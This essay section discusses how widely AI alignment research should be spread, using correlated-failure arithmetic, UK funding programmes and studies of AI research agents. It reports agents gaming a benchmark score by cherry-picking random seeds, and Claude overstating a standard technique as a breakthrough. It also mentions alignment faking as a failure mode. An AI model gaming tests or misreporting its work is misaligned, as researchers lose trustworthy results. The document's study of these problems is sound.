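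They disagree more about what to do in the meantime. Soares estimated that with only three to six people working on it, the most relevant theoretical work would take about a century at its recent pace to produce the understanding needed. Soares saw this as a reason to recruit fifty people, in case one of them found a shortcut. A young researcher who expects very capable AI within ten years could accept every step of Soares's argument and still choose to study existing models.

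## How widely should safety research be spread, and what could spread it?

The main reason to spread safety research across more approaches is that the most popular methods might all fail for the same reason. The reasons against are that the field is small and may be short of time, and that companies may never use some of the alternatives. Funders have tried several ways of supporting less common approaches, but most of these attempts are too recent to judge. AI systems that do research have made it much cheaper to test unpopular ideas, although without direction they tend to choose the same few ideas.

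### Methods that fail together

AI companies increasingly describe their safety plans as defence in depth, using several protections so that one can catch what another misses. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, point out that the benefit depends on whether the protections fail independently. If ten methods each have a 10% chance of failing, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but 10% if the methods always fail together.

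Real methods probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose a family of methods relies on people being able to recognise a good answer, and there is a 20% chance that they can't do this for very capable AI, in which case every method in the family fails. If they can, each method still has an independent 10% chance of failing. A single method then fails with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 28%, and n methods from the family all fail with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1ⁿ. If each method had the same 28% chance of failing but the failures were independent, all n would fail with probability 0.28ⁿ.

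| Number of methods | Chance that all fail if they share the assumption | Chance that all fail if they are independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 28% |
| 2 | 20.8% | 7.8% |
| 5 | 20.0% | 0.2% |

Two independent methods therefore protect much better than five that share an assumption. Adding more methods that rely on it hardly helps, because none of them can reduce the 20% risk that the assumption is false.

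An independent method can add more protection than further methods from the same family, even if it is much less reliable. If one method from the family fails 28% of the time and an unrelated one fails 70% of the time, the chance that both fail is 0.28 × 0.7, or 19.6%. That is slightly lower than the chance that five methods from the family all fail. A funder who ranked methods by their individual chances of success would put the unrelated method last.

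Dung and Mai checked seven alignment methods against seven conditions that might make them fail, such as a sudden jump in AI's abilities or a model that only pretends to be aligned. The three methods that are easiest to add to current models shared almost all their weaknesses. These were training on people's ratings, training on another AI's ratings, and using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. Debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a human judge, seemed to complement representation engineering, which changes a model's behaviour by adjusting its activations. Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often favour methods that fail for different reasons from the leading ones, even if those methods fail more often.

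The comparison reflects two researchers' judgement and records only whether a weakness seems to apply, not how likely it is. The table and text also differ on some weaknesses of iterated amplification, so that method's good score is doubtful. The finding about the three cheap methods is more convincing, because all three rely on similar training and on someone being able to judge a model's answers.

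The arithmetic also assumes that any one working method would be enough and that developers can use all of them at once, but some methods are hard to combine. Scientist AI, a system proposed by Yoshua Bengio and others, would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own. It would need a different kind of training, so a company couldn't just add it to an existing chatbot. Developers would have to switch to it, which would help only if they discovered in time that their first choice had failed.

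### Will there be time to change course?

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, doubt that developers would find out in time. In most sciences, a field that backs the wrong idea loses some years and then corrects itself. Nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible "aether" until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. But nobody can safely release a dangerous AI system to see whether it misbehaves, so alignment researchers have to rely on indirect tests. If they are too optimistic, a catastrophe could come before the correction. This is a good reason to develop alternatives before the popular methods visibly fail.

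Adrià Garriga-Alonso thinks developers can fail many times and learn from each failure. Transformer quotes his written argument that new models cost so much and improve so smoothly that no single one will gain a decisive advantage. If he is right, the field can concentrate on today's best methods and look for others when it runs into trouble. Even then, it would help to have a few people already working on alternatives, since a new approach can take years to develop.

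### The case for concentrating

A field can spread itself too thinly. If an approach needs 20 people before it produces anything useful, 100 researchers can support five approaches, but splitting them evenly among ten would achieve nothing. Klinger and colleagues suggest using a method from conservation economics to estimate the "minimum viable threshold" below which a research topic can't sustain itself. The threshold must vary a lot. Two people can make progress on a theorem, but an alternative to the standard way of training large models could need a big team and a lot of computing power.

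If very capable AI arrives in five years, a safety approach that needs fifteen will be too late unless something speeds it up.

Companies may also refuse to use a method that works. Researchers use the term "safety tax" for the extra expense and lost performance that come with making a system safe. Dung and Mai expect Scientist AI to be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, so a company that adopted it would risk falling behind its competitors. This is a problem for supporters of a diverse portfolio, because companies tend to have the least reason to adopt the methods that differ most from current ones. Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects could develop such methods, and that political pressure could make companies more willing to accept the safety tax.

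Finally, an approach may be neglected because people looked at it and found little of value. AE Studio, the technology company that surveyed alignment researchers, has argued for taking "many shots on goal" with neglected approaches. Its ten examples range from copying the brain's mechanisms for empathy to using brain–computer interfaces to make alignment researchers more capable. It acknowledges that many of these ideas may be ill-conceived. Klinger and colleagues likewise accept that some variety in AI research may be a bad sign, if it exists only because academics lack the skills or equipment to use better methods. We can't tell from the small number of people working on an approach whether the field has overlooked it or rejected it.

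### What we would have to estimate

In a simplified model, an alternative approach prevents a failure only if three things happen: the existing methods all fail, the alternative works in that situation, and developers use it. Suppose the chances are 20%, 30% and 25%. Developing the alternative then reduces the overall risk by 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.25, or 1.5 percentage points. Spending the same money on the existing methods would do more good if it could reduce their shared risk from 20% to 18%, perhaps by finding a way to test their common assumption. But if developers had a 50% chance of using the alternative, developing it would reduce the risk by 3 points and be the better investment.

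Two people could therefore agree about the science and still disagree about the portfolio because one of them expects more of AI companies or governments. The 30% is also easy to misjudge. It is the alternative's chance of working when everything else has failed, and those cases are likely to be difficult, so it may be well below the alternative's overall chance of working.

None of these estimates can be precise. Bowkis and colleagues list judging whether a body of research is broad enough as a task that people do unreliably and that is hard to check. With so much uncertainty, I would neither put all the money into the current favourites nor give a little to every idea.

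 A few alternatives, each with enough people for a fair trial, seem a better choice.

### Grants for less common approaches

The largest recent attempt to broaden alignment research is the Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) launched in July 2025 with government, company and charitable partners. According to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the first round attracted more than 800 applications from 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 applications and funded 60, about one in thirteen of those submitted. The total budget was £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million.

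The programme's projects draw on mathematics, economics, cognitive science and other fields. One grant supports work on Scientist AI. Another went to economists, including Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, who study how rules and information affect behaviour and want to use that work to control AI systems. The programme therefore seems to have drawn in people and ideas from outside the usual safety teams.

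The Alignment Project's selection rules may still have worked against the most unusual proposals. AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) states that the programme had no preference between theory and experiment, but that an application had to pass all five criteria: relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and capacity. If a conventional project has an independent 90% chance of passing each criterion, it has a 59% chance of passing all five. If an unusual project has only a 60% chance on feasibility and on actionability, and 90% on the other three, its overall chance is 26%. Being highly innovative would not make up for failing either of those two criteria.

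A researcher on AISI's staff worked with each shortlisted applicant for about three weeks to improve the proposal, and took no part in the final decision. This should have helped newcomers who had a good idea but didn't know what alignment reviewers expect. But the same staff also reviewed the initial applications, so their tastes may have influenced which ideas were shortlisted.

AISI recommended that projects last between six months and two years, so it is too early to judge most of the results. One useful measure will be how many newcomers stay in the field. AISI originally said it would open another round in the summer. *The Alignment Project* later said a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though AISI expected to offer other academic grants. Without further funding, an economist who moves into alignment for a single grant may have to return to economics when it ends.

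The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) backed one alternative on a larger scale. It published the plan for its Safeguarded AI programme in early 2024. The programme aimed to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees of safety, and to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its actions against those guarantees. One part of the programme would have paid a dedicated team to develop the machine learning this required.

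ARIA cancelled that competition shortly before applications closed. The programme's director, David Dalrymple, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that ordinary AI models were improving so quickly that they would probably soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. Dalrymple had thought it more likely than not that no team would win. ARIA moved the £18 million to software tools for mathematical modelling and proof. Ammann explains in *Safeguarded AI* that by May 2026, international agreement on gatekeepers also looked less likely. The programme now focuses on making society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity, and is due to end in late 2027.

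This episode partly supports the case for concentrating research, because progress in the dominant approach made part of an alternative unnecessary before work on it began. But ARIA did not abandon mathematical proof, and the better models should make its tools more useful. The larger loss is the original goal of controlling powerful AI through gatekeepers, which required international agreement as well as research.

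### Prizes, computing power, lotteries and critiques

AE Studio planned small prizes for suggesting neglected alignment ideas, including ideas people had no time to pursue themselves, and a $50,000 competition for safety-focused businesses. Prizes for ideas are cheap, but the field may not be short of ideas. Anthropic researchers who automate alignment research report having far more exciting directions than people to work on them. The student with the symbolic project already had an idea but needed tools, colleagues and a salary.

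Public grants can also address a shortage of computing power. The US National Science Foundation began a pilot in 2024 that gives researchers computing time, and the Alignment Project offers cloud computing credits. These grants make academics less dependent on companies, but they are most useful for approaches that need a lot of computing power, which are often the popular ones. Someone working on agent foundations would usually benefit more from a salary.

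A grant lottery could reduce the effect of reviewers' tastes. Since 2013 the Health Research Council of New Zealand has awarded its Explorer grants by lottery among applications that pass a basic check. Suppose 100 safety proposals are good enough to fund, ten of them are unusual, and there is money for 20. If reviewers slightly prefer conventional work, all 20 grants might go to conventional proposals. A lottery would fund two unusual ones on average, with about a 90% chance of funding at least one. But it would also make no use of what reviewers know about which proposals are best. If people expect unusual work to harm their careers, they may never propose it, and a lottery would then reproduce the imbalance in the applications.

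Major conferences now also accept position papers, ICML since 2024 and NeurIPS since 2025, so a critic of the field's direction can publish there without inventing a method. This may help doubters find each other, but it doesn't fund work on alternatives. Researchers could also already publish some critiques as ordinary papers, as they did with the disappointing tests of sparse autoencoders.

### Why planners may choose badly

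Klinger and colleagues favour policies to preserve variety in AI research, but they warn of three obstacles. First, governments have the same incentive as researchers to back whatever looks most promising now, especially if they think they are in a race with other countries. Second, governments know less than applicants about the quality of unusual work. Experts are scarce in neglected areas, so applicants can exaggerate how original or promising a project is, and public money may go to poor research. Third, most public research budgets are tiny compared with those of big technology companies.

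The information problem applies fully to safety research. A funder who wants methods that fail independently has to work out why each one would fail on systems that don't exist yet. ARIA employed specialists and still misjudged how quickly ordinary models would improve.

Scale is less of a problem for safety research than for AI as a whole. If a researcher costs £150,000 a year, the Alignment Project's £27 million would pay for about 90 people for two years, in a technical field with around 600 full-time staff. A programme of this size could noticeably change what the field studies, but it would have almost no effect on how companies build their models. To give companies a reason to adopt different methods, Klinger and colleagues suggest combining research grants with regulation, such as penalties when algorithms fail.

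### Can AI researchers test the neglected ideas?

AI agents could make the planner's mistakes much less harmful. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude the problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. They scored each method by how far it closed the gap between the weak model and a strong model trained on correct answers. If the weak model is right 60% of the time and the strong model trained on correct answers is right 80% of the time, a score of 0.5 means the method produced a strong model that is right 70% of the time.

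Two of the researchers spent seven days adjusting four existing methods and scored 0.23. The agents scored 0.97 within five days, for about $18,000 in total. They succeeded with several directions that the researchers had expected to fail, as supporters of neglected approaches would hope.

The comparison favors the agents, which had a combined 800 hours of working time and could submit as many answers for scoring as they liked. They also found ways to cheat, such as trying many random starting points and keeping the one that happened to score best. When the team tried one of the best methods on a production model, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. Tests on small models can therefore suggest which neglected ideas deserve more attention, but they can't show that those ideas will work on production models.

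The experiment also produced a clear case of crowding. Wen and colleagues gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as using interpretability tools. When they ran nine agents without these directions, the agents soon concentrated on a few methods, made slower progress and ended with a lower score. The agents could read each other's findings, so some of them may have been copying. But when the team had Claude write a large set of ideas before any experiments, those ideas were skewed towards the same methods. Copying can't explain that, so the model's own bias towards those methods must have contributed.

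Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, found a similar tendency on a much larger scale. They used five kinds of research agent, running on five language models, to produce 219,655 ideas in 12 fields. Each agent started from five related papers and was told to propose something new. The average distance in meaning between two ideas in the same research area was 7.5% smaller than between two human papers, and mathematics was the only field without such a gap. Combining ideas from different language models recovered only about a third of the lost variety.

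Four of the five models were small, but the most capable, GPT-5.4, had the largest gap, so better models may not solve the problem by themselves. Some of the similarity could come from the agents' standard format for writing up ideas. Tang and Yang also found that the agents stayed closer to their starting papers than later human researchers did. That comparison is less fair, because the agents had to build on all five starting papers, while a human paper counted if it cited any of them, perhaps only in passing.

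However, *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared agents' proposals with papers that researchers later wrote, and found that the agents often chose the same problems for the same reasons but proposed different methods. This could be useful in a field where people agree on the problems and crowd into a few methods. But a method that people didn't choose isn't necessarily good, and the agents may all propose the same alternative.

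Other studies found that agents settle on an idea too early. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), an agent that found a helpful component in its first hour often spent the rest of its time adjusting the settings around it. Claude also repeatedly presented a standard training technique as a creative breakthrough. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes agents that committed to unpromising approaches even though their instructions set a minimum period for exploration. The experts who had worked on the same questions said the agents' hypotheses resembled their own first attempts.

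Users may not notice the narrowing. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out that a thousand ideas can each seem new compared with the existing literature and still be variations on a few templates. Funders or companies that score ideas one at a time will miss this. They would need to compare the ideas with each other, or assign different directions from the start, as Wen and colleagues did.

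The way some laboratories set up their research agents could encourage crowding. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), which describes Anthropic's later work on ten alignment failures, five agents worked on each failure. All five read the same survey of earlier research and the same leaderboard before choosing what to try. Sharing this information saves effort and spreads good results quickly, but Zollman's simulations suggest it could also lead the agents to drop a promising method after a few bad results.

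Trying many different methods is cheap, at least for problems with a clear score. Wen and colleagues spent about $2,000 per agent, so a funder who didn't know which of 50 neglected methods to try could test them all on a similar problem for around $100,000. The agents would also record their failures, which researchers rarely publish. Agent foundations would benefit much less, because nobody knows how to score whether a new concept of agency is the right one.

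Using one model for all this work would create a new shared weakness. Bowkis and colleagues warn that agents with the same weights and training are likely to make related mistakes, and that training them to please human reviewers favours mistakes the reviewers miss. If one model developed and tested fifty methods, they could all depend on the same error of judgement. Having people or a differently trained model repeat the most important tests would reduce that risk, although models trained on much the same data may still share some errors.
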